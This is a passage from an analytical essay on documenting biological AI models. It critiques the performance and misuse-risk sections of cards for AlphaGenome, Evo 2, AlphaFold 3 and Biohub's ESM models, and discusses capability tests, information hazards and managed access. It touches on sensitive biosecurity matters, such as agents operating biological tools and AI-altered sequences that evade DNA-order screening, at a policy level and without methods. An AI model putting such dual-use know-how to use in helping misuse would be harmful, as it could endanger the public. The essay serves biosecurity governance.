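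These results show that a willing journal can get its authors to produce reports, but not what share of biology papers would satisfy DOME, because *GigaScience* rejects work that cannot meet its minimum standard for open data and code. Edmunds and colleagues are also current or former employees of the publisher, and they say that measuring the benefits will take larger and longer studies.

### AlphaGenome: wins and losses in one table

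Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome* card has one of the better performance sections among cards for biological models. The developers tested the model on genome tracks and variant effects. In the genome track tests, the model predicts a laboratory signal, such as the amount of RNA, at each position along stretches of DNA kept out of training. In the variant effect tests, it predicts what changes when one version of a DNA sequence replaces another.

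Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model on 22 of 24 track evaluations and 25 of 26 variant evaluations. It then lists individual results, including these:

| Evaluation | Metric | AlphaGenome | Compared with | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA coverage, letter by letter | Pearson correlation | 0.59 | Borzoi | 28.2% |
| CAGE coverage, in blocks of 128 letters | Pearson correlation | 0.71 | Enformer | −0.3% |
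| Differences between cell types in how DNA folds | Pearson correlation | 0.42 | Orca | 42.3% |
| Variants that change a gene's activity (eQTL) | Spearman correlation | 0.49 | Borzoi | 25.5% |
| Variants that change where an RNA ends (paQTL) | auPRC | 0.63 | Borzoi | 7.3% |
| Rare variants that disrupt splicing (MFASS) | auPRC | 0.51 | Pangolin | −5.7% |

CAGE measures where cells start copying a gene into RNA, and in splicing, cells then cut and rejoin that RNA. The auPRC, or area under the precision–recall curve, is high when a model finds the true cases without too many false alarms.

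Every row gives a metric and a competing model, so a biologist can use the results where the model lost as well as where it won. Someone who studies rare splicing variants can see that Pangolin did better on MFASS and try that model first. Readers can also see that the 42.3% improvement in predicting how DNA folding differs between cell types brings the correlation to only 0.42.

AlphaGenome's model card lists 20 of the 24 track evaluations and 17 of the 26 variant evaluations. Another model outperformed AlphaGenome in two of the track evaluations, but the card shows a negative figure only for CAGE, so the other must be among the four track evaluations that Google DeepMind left out.

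The card doesn't include the explanation its last column needs. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, explain that for classification tasks they adjusted the relative improvement for what a random guess would score. They give the paQTL scores as 0.629 for AlphaGenome and 0.621 for Borzoi, a raw improvement of about 1.3%. That test had one negative for every positive, so guessing scores about 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores leaves 0.129 and 0.121, and the improvement becomes roughly 7%. The adjustment is defensible, but a reader of the card would assume a much bigger gap between the models. Adding a column for the competitor's score would solve this.

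Two rows use a measure called profile JSD, for which lower is better and 0 is perfect. Avsec and colleagues explain this in the paper, but the card lists the JSD values of 0.51 and 0.46 among correlations, for which higher is better, without marking the difference. The card also reports one of these wins, over the model ChromBPNet on DNase data, as 6.4%, while the paper reports it as 9.5%.

More importantly for users, the eQTL row doesn't make clear that AlphaGenome predicts the direction of a variant's effect (whether the gene becomes more or less active) much better than its size. The row's correlation of 0.49 reflects both. In one analysis of 17,675 eQTL variants, Avsec and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 with direction included and 0.10 when they compared only the sizes. Google DeepMind labels the row "Direction", but a geneticist who wants to rank variants by the strength of their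 effect could easily miss that hint.

Users also need to know which version of the model was tested. For the track evaluations, the developers trained separate versions on three-quarters of the genome and tested each on parts of the remaining quarter. The sample code on the card loads a different version, called "all_folds", whose training covered the whole reference genome. This is normal practice, since more training data usually helps, but it means that the track scores come from models closely related to the one users download. Google DeepMind does state that the variant scores come from the final, distilled model, a single network trained to imitate several others.

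The card gives no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether the 0.3% deficit in the CAGE row, about 0.002 on a score of 0.71, is a real difference in performance. It also gives no results by tissue, although AlphaGenome predicts 5,930 human tracks across many tissues and cell types. Someone who studies the pancreas sees only the overall average. Avsec and colleagues did compare the models across 49 tissues for eQTLs, so the developers could have linked to a table of those results.

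Google DeepMind describes AlphaGenome's limitations specifically enough to be useful. It warns that the model has difficulty with DNA elements more than 100,000 letters from the gene they control, and with patterns specific to a cell type or tissue. The company also says it did not design or validate AlphaGenome for personal genomes, so a hospital would know that the model isn't meant for analyzing patients' whole genomes. Predicting gene activity from everything in one person's DNA is harder than judging one variant at a time, and models of this kind are known to do it badly.

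Users whose task isn't in the tables still have to test the model themselves. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (2026) reports such a test on 166 variants in DNA fragments that boost gene activity in lung cells. AlphaGenome's RNA predictions were barely better than chance at picking out the 29 variants that changed the fragments' activity, with an area under the curve of 0.52. This result does not contradict the card, because the sample is small and the experiment measured the fragments outside their normal place in the genome. But a biologist who had read "25 of 26" might have expected more accurate predictions.

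### Evo 2: a large model with scores for smaller ones

NVIDIA's documentation page for Evo 2 begins by describing a model with 40 billion parameters. Further down, it reports an accuracy test on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. NVIDIA's staff repeated an Arc Institute experiment on 3,893 single-letter variants whose effects another group had measured in the laboratory. Without training Evo 2 specifically for the task, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the normal and altered sequences, on the theory that a damaging change makes a sequence look less natural.

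| Version tested | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute's | 1 billion | 0.73 |
| NVIDIA's | 1 billion | 0.76 |
| NVIDIA's | 7 billion | 0.87 |

The 40-billion-parameter model is not in the table. The rise from 0.76 to 0.87 suggests it might do better, but that is a guess. NVIDIA did measure the 40-billion-parameter model's speed, and reports that the 7-billion-parameter model processes about 4.9 times as many tokens per step. A developer choosing between the two can therefore compare their speed but not their accuracy.

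The test was still useful for checking NVIDIA's conversion of Arc's models to its own software, and the two results for the smallest model suggest that the conversion broke nothing. But the test is limited evidence of how well Evo 2 works, because it covers only one human gene, BRCA1, and includes no competing model or confidence intervals. Although NVIDIA describes Evo 2 as covering "all domains of life", a plant or bacterial geneticist can't learn from the BRCA1 results how well it works on her own organism.

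A developer who publishes a model in several sizes should give each size its own row in the results table and write "not tested" wherever a size wasn't tested. Otherwise people will assume the best score on the page belongs to the largest model.

### Shared benchmarks

NVIDIA chose to test on BRCA1, and Google DeepMind chose its 50 evaluations. Developers who choose their own tests can pick ones that suit their model, even unintentionally. Biohub's *Accelerating AI in biology with community-driven benchmarks* describes this as a common problem. It also says that the same model gets different scores in different laboratories because they implement the test differently. Biohub says researchers spend three weeks building evaluation code for work that should take three hours.

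Its answer is a shared set of tests. The first release covers six tasks for single-cell models:

- grouping similar cells
- labelling cell types
- combining data from different species
- predicting how cells respond to a disturbance
- placing cells in order along a process
- carrying disease labels over from one species to another

Each task has several metrics, so others will notice if a developer reports only the most flattering one. CZI's *cz-benchmarks Documentation* describes a Python package that runs the models, carries out the tasks and calculates the scores. Two developers who use the same version of the package on the same data can compare their results, which they could not safely do with figures from their own papers. The card should name the package version, task and dataset next to each score. The package started with single-cell data and does not yet cover protein and DNA models,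 but CZI plans to add other fields later.

The main objection to shared benchmarks, which Biohub concedes, is that when a whole field aims at the same few tests, developers learn to do well on those tests and the results create an "illusion of progress". cz-benchmarks could make this worse because developers can easily run it during training. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version has in effect used the test data to build the model. Walsh and colleagues ask developers to confirm that they did not tune their models on the evaluation data, and a card that reports benchmark scores should include the same confirmation. Biohub plans to add test data that developers cannot see in advance and to keep changing the tasks.

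A model can also do well on a sound benchmark and be of little use in the laboratory. In a hypothetical comparison of two models that rank mutations in an enzyme, model A has a rank correlation of 0.50 with laboratory measurements across all mutations, and model B has 0.45. A protein engineer who can make only 50 variants cares only about the top of each list. If 6 of model A's top 50 improve the enzyme and 15 of model B's do, model B is more than twice as useful to her despite its lower benchmark score. A developer who has made and tested some of the model's suggestions should report on the card how many were tried and how many worked.

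## Reporting misuse risk and safeguards

Many biological models are dual use, meaning the same ability, such as ranking mutations in viral proteins, can be used to help or to harm. High scores in the performance section can therefore be a reason to examine the risk of misuse more closely.

Developers who discuss misuse on a card usually give it one short paragraph that mixes three kinds of information.

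| | What it tells the reader | How the developer produces it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How someone could cause harm with the model, and why the developer decided to release it | Reasoning about misuse, often with outside experts | "We judged that the model adds little to existing tools" |
| Capability evaluation | Whether the model can perform a task that matters for misuse | Running the model on a test | "The model scored 0.43, compared with 0.41 for an older model" |
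| Safeguard | What the developer did to make misuse harder | Leaving out data, filtering requests or outputs, or controlling access | "Our website blocks sequences from controlled pathogens" |

A developer can assess a model's risks, test the model, or add safeguards without doing the other two. For example, a team can assess risks in a meeting without running any tests, or add a filter to its website without working out which threat the filter should stop. If a model card mentions only "safety measures", a biosecurity reviewer has to guess which of the three the team carried out.

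### Assessing the risk

The team first asks who might misuse the model and for what purpose. It then considers what the model would add to the tools and data those people already have, and what they would still lack, such as laboratory skills and equipment. Finally, it weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and decides whether to release the model freely, add safeguards or keep it private. Most of this relies on judgement, so readers need to know who made the judgements and why.

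Few laboratories have the resources for a long assessment of every model. In advice to the US government, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended a risk assessment or pre-release evaluation for three kinds of biological model: those whose developers claim a capability of concern, those trained on highly sensitive biological data, and those trained with very large amounts of computing. For the last group, it used the threshold in a 2023 executive order, which covered models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but developers can still use the threshold as a rough guide to which models need closer assessment.

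The invented laboratory that predicts the melting temperatures of bacterial enzymes meets none of these conditions, so a few sentences would be enough:

> We considered misuse in March 2026. The model ranks single changes in bacterial enzymes by their effect on stability, and we know of no way it would help someone cause large-scale harm. We did not run any misuse tests.

The last sentence tells the reader that the conclusion rests on reasoning alone.

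### Which capabilities to test first

Developers who test their models for misuse risk have to choose which of many conceivable harms to test for. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues base their priorities on US policy for laboratory research, where scientists and officials have argued for decades about which experiments are too dangerous to run without special oversight. They propose starting with capabilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something transmissible enough to cause a human pandemic, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants.

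The laboratory research behind these categories concerns traits such as which tissues a pathogen infects, how easily it spreads and how ill it makes people. Pannu and colleagues give examples for each category of what an AI model might do. When they wrote, they considered only one example, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and validated. Others had computer results but no laboratory confirmation, or were still in development.

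Pannu and colleagues focus on pandemics because evaluations take a lot of effort and nobody can test for every possible accident or crime. A toxin, or a pathogen that does not spread between people, can harm a large group, but the damage is limited to those exposed. A transmissible pathogen can keep spreading, strain hospitals and force governments into severe containment measures. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice instead gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

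This ordering suits a model trained on viral genomes better than one that designs small proteins, which might be more relevant to toxins than to pandemics. A developer who follows it should state on the card that they did not test for toxin risks. Otherwise, readers may take a good result on pandemic-related tasks to mean that the model is safe overall.

Pannu and colleagues also advise against building evaluations around lists of named pathogens. Biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous trait does not have to come from a listed species. A developer who tested a model only on proteins from listed agents would learn little about whether it could add a worrying trait to something unlisted. Lists also fall behind the technology and can give people a false sense of security. They are easy to follow, though, and remain useful for controlling access to whole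 organisms.

### Turning a capability into a test

Testers can question a chatbot in plain English, or give it to one group of volunteers and compare them with a group working without it. Neither method suits a protein language model, which takes amino acids as input and returns probabilities. The developer has to find a computational task that stands in for the capability:

1. The team describes the capability in general terms, such as predicting which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies.
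2. It chooses a task that fits the model's inputs and outputs. According to Pannu and colleagues, the evaluation of Evo 2 reused ProteinGym, an existing benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations.
3. Where the test needs laboratory work, the team looks for a harmless substitute, because making and testing a dangerous design could itself cause an accident. The US government has asked for such "peaceful proxy" evaluations.
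4. It runs the same task on the best tool that people can already get. The difference between the two scores is the uplift, or what the new model adds.
5. It compares the uplift with a threshold that it set before the test, along with the action to take if the model crosses it.

Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose before training what they would do if a model crossed the threshold. Options include data exclusion, restricted access and a government review. Developers will be tempted to skip this step, but a team that sees the score first can find a reason to accept it, especially after a year's work on the model.

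The choice of proxy can also mislead. A model may do much better or much worse on viruses that infect bacteria than on viruses that infect people, so a developer who uses one as a proxy for the other should explain why it is suitable.

Small laboratory tests can miss a real capability altogether. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, cites an experiment in which scientists used Evo 2 to design phages. Of the 285 designs they synthesised, 16 worked, or 5.6%. If they had made only 20, and each had the same independent chance of working, the probability that all of them would fail is:

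(1 − 0.056)²⁰ ≈ 0.32

A team that stopped at 20 designs would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes and concluding that the model could not do the task. If none of *n* designs works, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, which is 14% for 20 designs. A model card that reports no successes is much more informative if it also gives the number of designs tried.

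Most tests also examine the model alone, whereas a user might operate it through an AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out tasks using other software. Biological tools generally need an expert operator, which keeps many people from misusing them. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that agents may weaken this barrier and notes that few assessments have examined agents and tools together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each part alone. The card should therefore state whether the developers tested the model with an agent, and when. An evaluation from 2024 could be out of date even though the model's weights have not changed, because the agents that can operate it have improved.

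### A promise to test before release

Many of the scientists who build protein design tools have publicly promised to carry out such tests. The promise grew out of a 2023 meeting of computational biologists, ethicists, publishers and White House science officials at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. The resulting statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, appeared in 2024. According to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, more than 170 scientists who lead research teams signed it.

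Signatories commit to evaluating AI systems for "meaningful safety and security concerns prior to release" and to helping develop shared evaluation methods. Two of the eight authors on the paper by Pannu and colleagues signed and support the statement, but the paper also describes its gaps. The commitments are voluntary and do not define which capabilities count as dangerous. When the paper appeared, the signatories had not yet discussed testing standards, so a laboratory that spent a month on proxy experiments and one that spent an afternoon on a benchmark could both fairly claim to have met the commitment.

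A developer who has signed the statement could cite it on the card, but a reader would learn only that the developer intended to test. A year after the statement, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. They also note that academic norms favour publishing code and weights openly, which makes oversight harder.

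### AlphaFold 3: a careful argument without test results

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it published *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, a seven-page explanation of why it considered the model safe to release. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. In the document, Griffin, Howard and colleagues define biosecurity as protection against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. This definition lets them weigh biosecurity benefits against risks, and they describe how scientists used earlier versions of AlphaFold to study cholera, tuberculosis and a possible malaria vaccine.

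The main threat they consider is that someone could use AI biology models to design pathogens or toxins that spread more easily or do more harm. They argue that AlphaFold 3 needs separate treatment because it predicts structures rather than designing new molecules, although they acknowledge that AlphaFold's success helped advance protein design.

An internal team worked with outside experts to assess the ethics and safety of AlphaFold 3, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment. The assessors compared the model with other AI biology tools and with the Protein Data Bank, which already offers structures from viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 brings no "material uplift in risk" over other readily available structure predictors.

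The reasoning is clear enough for an outsider to argue with. For instance, a critic could accept that AlphaFold 3 does not design proteins, but reply that someone designing proteins could use it to check candidates from another program. The conclusion is harder to check, because Griffin and colleagues give no test scores, do not name the competing tools and do not define "material". They consulted more than 50 experts in fields from DNA synthesis to national security, but those consultations spanned the whole development of AlphaFold, and their biosecurity work on it began in 2020. They do not say how many of the experts considered AlphaFold 3, or whether any disagreed with the decision.

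Comparing a new model only with the best existing one can also hide cumulative gains. Suppose each of ten successive models is 5% better than the last at some worrying task. Each developer could reasonably report a small uplift, but the tenth model would be 63% better than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Developers could avoid this problem by also reporting how the new model compares with a fixed older one, such as ESM-2 for protein language models.

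Google DeepMind offered most of AlphaFold 3's capabilities through a free website, AlphaFold Server, and blocked a small number of viral protein sequences there. Griffin and colleagues describe the block as an experiment to learn how screening might work for more powerful future models, and they wanted to avoid turning away legitimate users. By their account, the decision to release did not depend on the block. Many developers do not make clear whether their release decisions depended on their safeguards.

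The company's card for AlphaGenome, by contrast, has no misuse section. The omission may be justified, since predicting measurements from human and mouse DNA seems a long way from designing a pathogen. Still, two sentences would have shown readers that someone had considered the question. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a four-step safety process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring, using the company's general-purpose model Gemini as the example. It mentions AlphaGenome only as a tool that could help, for example by detecting and characterising pathogens from their sequences. Neither document states whether AlphaGenome itself went through the four steps.

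### Biohub's "Frontier Safety" sections

Biohub made misuse a standard heading on its model cards in 2026. On 27 May, Biohub (2026) announced the protein language model ESMC, the structure predictor ESMFold2, and ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. Its researchers also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind chosen targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the small designed proteins and 15–29% of the antibody-like ones bound their targets. Google DeepMind's argument that AlphaFold 3 is not a design tool would therefore not apply to ESMFold2.

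Biohub discusses misuse in a "Frontier Safety" section on each card, and most fully on the software's main page, *A world model of protein biology*. The section covers all three kinds of information. The announcement does not discuss misuse.

A safety team assesses benefits and risks before release and develops mitigations where necessary. It considers biosafety (accidents), biosecurity (here meaning misuse), and comparable open-source tools. The team assessed every part of the release, including the binder design system, the ESM Atlas, and the sparse autoencoders, which are add-ons that break down ESMC's internal calculations into features people can interpret.

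**Capability evaluations.** Biohub tested for "capability uplift for specific misuse-relevant functional tasks" before release. It refers readers to an appendix of the accompanying paper, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, for full details.

Biohub published the code and weights for the largest ESMC model, ESMFold2 and the sparse autoencoders, and openly released the ESM Atlas data and binder design system. These decisions were "informed by" the risk assessments. On its own free platform, Biohub detects and restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers whose work is affected can ask for elevated access.

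Biohub's account is better than those for most biological models. It reports that Biohub ran tests as well as an assessment, and that a decision followed. It also acknowledges that scientists have legitimate reasons to study the sequences Biohub blocks, and offers them a way to study them.

But the screening applies only to the hosted platform. On the same page, Biohub gives a few lines of code for running ESMC on a user's own computer, where no one checks the sequences. The case for releasing the downloadable models depends on the assessment and the evaluations, but the cards give no results from either. Biohub's *ESMC*, the card for the largest version, states that the tests concerned uplift but omits the tasks, the comparison model and the size of the difference. A one- or two-line summary could report the size of the uplift without describing anything dangerous, and the rest could stay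 in the appendix.

The cards also differ in small ways that affect what a reader would conclude:

- On the card for the structure predictor, Biohub's *ESMFold2*, the developers report a risk assessment but do not mention capability evaluations. A user who reads only that card might think nobody tested the model, or that the team tested only ESMC.
- Biohub uses the same safety text for the 600-million-parameter version of ESMC as for the largest. The release decision in that text names only the 6-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model's card explains the release of a different one.
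- Biohub lists three sources of training sequences for ESMC and does not mention any data exclusion. The ESM3-open card did report removing viral data, so virologists and safety reviewers will both want to know whether Biohub changed its policy or just left out the information.
- The only out-of-scope use on the ESMC card is anything that Biohub's acceptable use policy prohibits. A reader has to open another document to find out what that covers.

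Biohub's documents also disagree about the size of the training run. On the ESMC cards, the developers give 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest model, more than twice the threshold in the revoked executive order. But the table in Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, a blog post revised in September 2026, has 1.26 × 10²² for all three sizes, which would put the largest model at about an eighth of the threshold. A common rule of thumb for this kind of model is to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. With the post's own figures for parameters and tokens, that gives:

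6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (6.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²³

The cards are therefore right, and someone probably copied the smallest model's figure across the post's table. A regulator or reviewer who used compute figures to decide which models deserve scrutiny would have passed over ESMC after reading the post.

### What a reader should be able to find

These examples suggest that a risk section should include six items. A biosecurity reviewer needs all six to judge the decision, and a biologist choosing a model can read them in a minute.

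| Item | AlphaFold 3 statement | ESMC card | ESMFold2 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat considered | Design of more harmful or transmissible pathogens and toxins | "Misuse-relevant functional tasks", not named | Not named |
| Comparison tool | Protein Data Bank and other AI tools, not named | Not named | Not named |
| Evaluator | Internal team and council, with outside experts | Biohub; evaluators not named | Biohub's safety team |
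| Result | No "material uplift"; no scores | Left to the paper's appendix | Left to the paper's appendix |
| Uncertainty | Not given for the conclusion | Not on the card | Not on the card |
| Decision | Release through a free website | Code and weights published | Code and weights published |

All three documents state the decision, but none reports a measured result or its uncertainty. In-house testing can be good, and Pannu, who led the work on which capabilities to test first, is a co-author of Biohub's paper. But developers who assess their own models have an interest in the result, so the card should state who ran the tests, whether anyone outside the organisation checked them, and whether that person could have objected to the release.

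Here is how the six items might look for an invented protein language model:

> We asked whether this model could help someone make a virus that spreads more easily or escapes immunity. Two of our staff and one outside virologist did the assessment in March 2026. As a harmless substitute, we tested how well the model ranks mutations in 14 proteins from viruses that infect only bacteria. The average rank correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.41 for ESM-2, a difference of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.06). Before the test, we decided to withhold the weights if the upper end of the interval was above 0.10. Results on these proteins may not carry over to viruses that infect people. We did not test toxins, the effect of further training, or use by an AI agent. The virologist agreed with our decision to publish the weights.

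The developers compared their threshold with the upper limit of the confidence interval rather than the average, which prevents a test from looking reassuring just because it is small. With three proteins instead of 14, the interval would be about √(14/3) ≈ 2.2 times as wide. The same average difference of 0.02 would then have an upper limit of about 0.11, and their rule would have required the developers to withhold the weights or test more proteins.

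Like the statement on excluded data, this statement contains no sequences, mutations or methods that would help someone do harm. Some results are too sensitive to publish even without those details, and the developer has to decide what to withhold.

### Is there enough evidence to report?

Sceptics doubt that anyone knows enough about these risks to write a useful section on them. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Cohere, reviewed the published research on language models and biological tools. They found it early-stage, often speculative, and limited in methods and transparency. They took the available studies to suggest that the models at the time posed no immediate risk.

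AI has advanced a great deal since then, but measurements are still scarce. In an August 2026 post, Aharony and an unnamed colleague found much more published work on biological risks from general-purpose AI than on the security-relevant abilities of biological models themselves. They argue for more research but acknowledge that their case might be weak and that a single experiment could refute the apparent gap. The main obstacles to causing harm may also be laboratory skill and equipment rather than sequence design, in which case a better design model would make little difference. As of 2024, Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report of anyone using or trying to use an AI biology model to cause harm in this way.

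If the sceptics are right, a risk section can cause needless alarm or become a formality. A developer who lists frightening scenarios that its model cannot carry out may put off legitimate users and worry officials. Any developer with a safety team can also write that the team assessed the risks before release, even if the assessment was careless. The invented enzyme laboratory would gain nothing from three paragraphs on pandemics, and its readers might reasonably start skipping the risk section on every card.

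The usual reply to sceptics is that the evidence will stay poor unless developers publish what they find. Pannu and colleagues argue that accurate measurement favours neither side, and that it would be extremely informative to learn that most biological models have none of the capabilities of concern. Readers cannot learn this from model cards that mention an assessment without giving its results. If 40 developers each ran the same proxy test, used the same older model as a baseline, and published the scores, biologists could see whether the capability was rising and how fast. The sceptics' complaint about methods and transparency also supports this kind of reporting.

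I find the reply convincing for measured results, including null ones, but not for general assurances, which add no evidence. Published results will also lean towards good news, because a team that gets a worrying score may withhold its model and never publish a card. Pannu and colleagues suggest that developers share evaluations with each other and with governments through secure channels, which could capture some of the missing results.

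## Deciding what to publish and on what terms

Publishing models' scores on a shared misuse test would help biologists track a worrying capability, but someone who wanted to use that capability could also use the scores to find and download the highest-scoring model.

Biosecurity researchers call this kind of problem an information hazard. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Almost any biological finding could qualify, so the framework focuses on "information hazards of concern", which someone could turn into a serious, wide-ranging threat with little or no modification.

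### Openness and caution

The case for publishing everything is that a vague card harms the people who rely on it much more than it hinders misuse. A virologist may have no other warning that a model's scores for human viruses are meaningless. A skilled person with bad intentions can download open weights and test them, so a vague card might delay that person by an afternoon. Outside reviewers need the details to judge a developer's claims. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) describes how researchers protested in an open letter after *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. They said that even the peer reviewers had been unable to see the code, and so could not judge the developers' claims objectively. A regulator who reads only that a developer "assessed the risks" cannot judge that claim either.

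One reason for caution is that nobody can take back a published card. Choosing among more than a thousand biological models takes expertise, and a good card makes the choice much easier by listing what the developers tested, what they compared the model with and where it fails. Each fact may be harmless alone, but standard fields let anyone compare hundreds of models at once. A precise statement of excluded data also shows which data to add back. Rivera notes that soon after the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, others trained it on the viruses its developers had left out. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI agents may increasingly be able to imitate a restricted tool by working from its papers, documentation and benchmark data.

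LLM agents also weaken the case for withholding details from model cards. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could manage the first steps of using biological tools. If an agent can find a suitable tool without a detailed card, withholding the details achieves little. But nobody has shown that choosing a tool is what holds malicious people back. Designing something dangerous with a tool also takes much more than getting it to run, and Lee and colleagues call for separate tests of design ability.

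Both sides would consider most of a model card harmless to publish. They disagree about a few items, such as strong results on dangerous pathogens, the details of misuse tests and the weaknesses of safeguards. Developers can decide about those items separately and publish the rest.

### Compromises in use

Epoch AI published its database of biology models with the safeguard information redacted. Model names, training datasets and accessibility are public, and anyone with a "legitimate interest" can request the redacted information by email. The redaction makes some sense, because showing which models have safeguards also reveals which don't. But only about 3% of the models have any documented safeguard, so a model picked at random would almost certainly be unprotected anyway.

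RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, withheld the names of tools in their 2025 Global Risk Index. Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the team narrowed 1,131 tools to 57 and scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the tools in the top group, or at least eight of the 13, are open source.

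Withholding the names made follow-up research harder. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which US and British rules cover the protein engineering tools. They assumed the names had been left out deliberately and agreed with that decision, since naming tools alongside gaps in the rules could provide a "roadmap for misuse". But they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. That list left out ESM-2 and ESM3, which Epoch AI files under general-purpose models, and ProteinMPNN, an influential design tool that was missing from the data.

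Developers cannot learn from the published index whether their own tool is rated Red. RAND is building a successor with public summaries and more detailed assessments for trusted government audiences. It also plans a calculator that estimates a model's risk from characteristics the developer enters, though RAND says this won't serve as a safety certificate.

Other developers put a summary on the card and the details elsewhere. Biohub, for example, reports its misuse tests in a paper's appendix. This keeps the card short, but it does not restrict access to the details if anyone can open the appendix.

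Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, restricted access to material from a study in *Science*. The study tested whether AI-altered sequences could get past DNA suppliers' screening of orders, and some of its data and tools could have helped people evade that screening. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, give this tiered release as an example of managed access in academic publishing. They also interviewed a small organisation that planned a similar system, in which it would check each applicant's identity, affiliation and reasons. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every request and money on lawyers.

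### Three layers of documentation

A developer can combine these approaches by sorting information into a public card, a file available on request and a confidential report. Where each item goes depends on how many legitimate readers need it and how directly it would help someone do harm.

| Information | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and out-of-scope uses, input limits, licence | Public card | Every user needs them |
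| Data sources, filters and counts | Public card | Others need them to rebuild the dataset |
| Rule for excluding data, list versions, totals removed | Public card | Virologists need the warning, and the lists are usually public already |
| Ordinary performance, by species or protein family | Public card | Users need it to choose a model |
| Misuse assessment: threat, comparison tool, evaluator, overall result, uncertainty, decision | Public card | Readers can judge the decision without the test materials |
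| Types of safeguard, and whom to ask for access | Public card | Blocked researchers need a way in |
| Excluded sequences as a ready-made file | On request | Few people need it, and it saves a malicious reader work |
| Results for individual viruses that infect people | On request | Virologists need them, but they also rank tools for misuse |
| Misuse test methods and full scores | On request | Outside experts need them to check the summary |
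| Known ways around a safeguard | Confidential report | Only those who can fix or manage the problem need them |
| Specific dangerous designs or mutations found in testing | Confidential report | They could help someone cause harm directly |

Before seeing any results, developers should decide which ones to publish and which to share only on request. If they published scores on human viruses only when the scores were poor, a missing score would reveal that the model did well. They can base this decision on the training data instead. A developer who excluded human viruses from the training data could publish the results for each virus family, to show users where the model fails, and a developer who included them could share those results on request. Readers already know which data each model was trained on, so they would learn nothing new from a missing score.

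For harder cases, Atanda and colleagues propose that researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. A grid combines the two scores to place the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restrictions. Researchers can continue riskier work but may have to withhold methods or data, and in rare cases they stop the work. An independent body reviews the judgement, and the team repeats the assessment during and after the project. Atanda and colleagues designed the process for research at RAND, but a developer could apply it to any model card entry it is unsure about publishing.

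For the middle layer, the card should give a contact, the conditions for access and a deadline for replying. Otherwise, requests for material listed as "available on request" may go unanswered after the student who built the model has left. The confidential report also needs a recipient. A large company may have contacts in government, while a small laboratory might have to start with its university's biosafety committee or its funder.

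### Matching access to risk

The same reasoning applies to the model itself. In a framework written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, Carter and Butchello propose managed access to models. The conditions would depend on the model's risk and on whether users receive the full model (code, data and weights) or only use an API to query a copy that the developer hosts.

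| Risk level | Example | Full model | Through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein interacts with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers protein or DNA sequences from many kinds of organism, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs immune-evading variants of a virus used in gene therapy, and probably would not work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
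| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

Above level 1, the conditions are one step looser for a model offered only through an API, because the host can watch for unusual queries and keep its safeguards in place. An API also helps biologists who lack the hardware or skills to run the model themselves.

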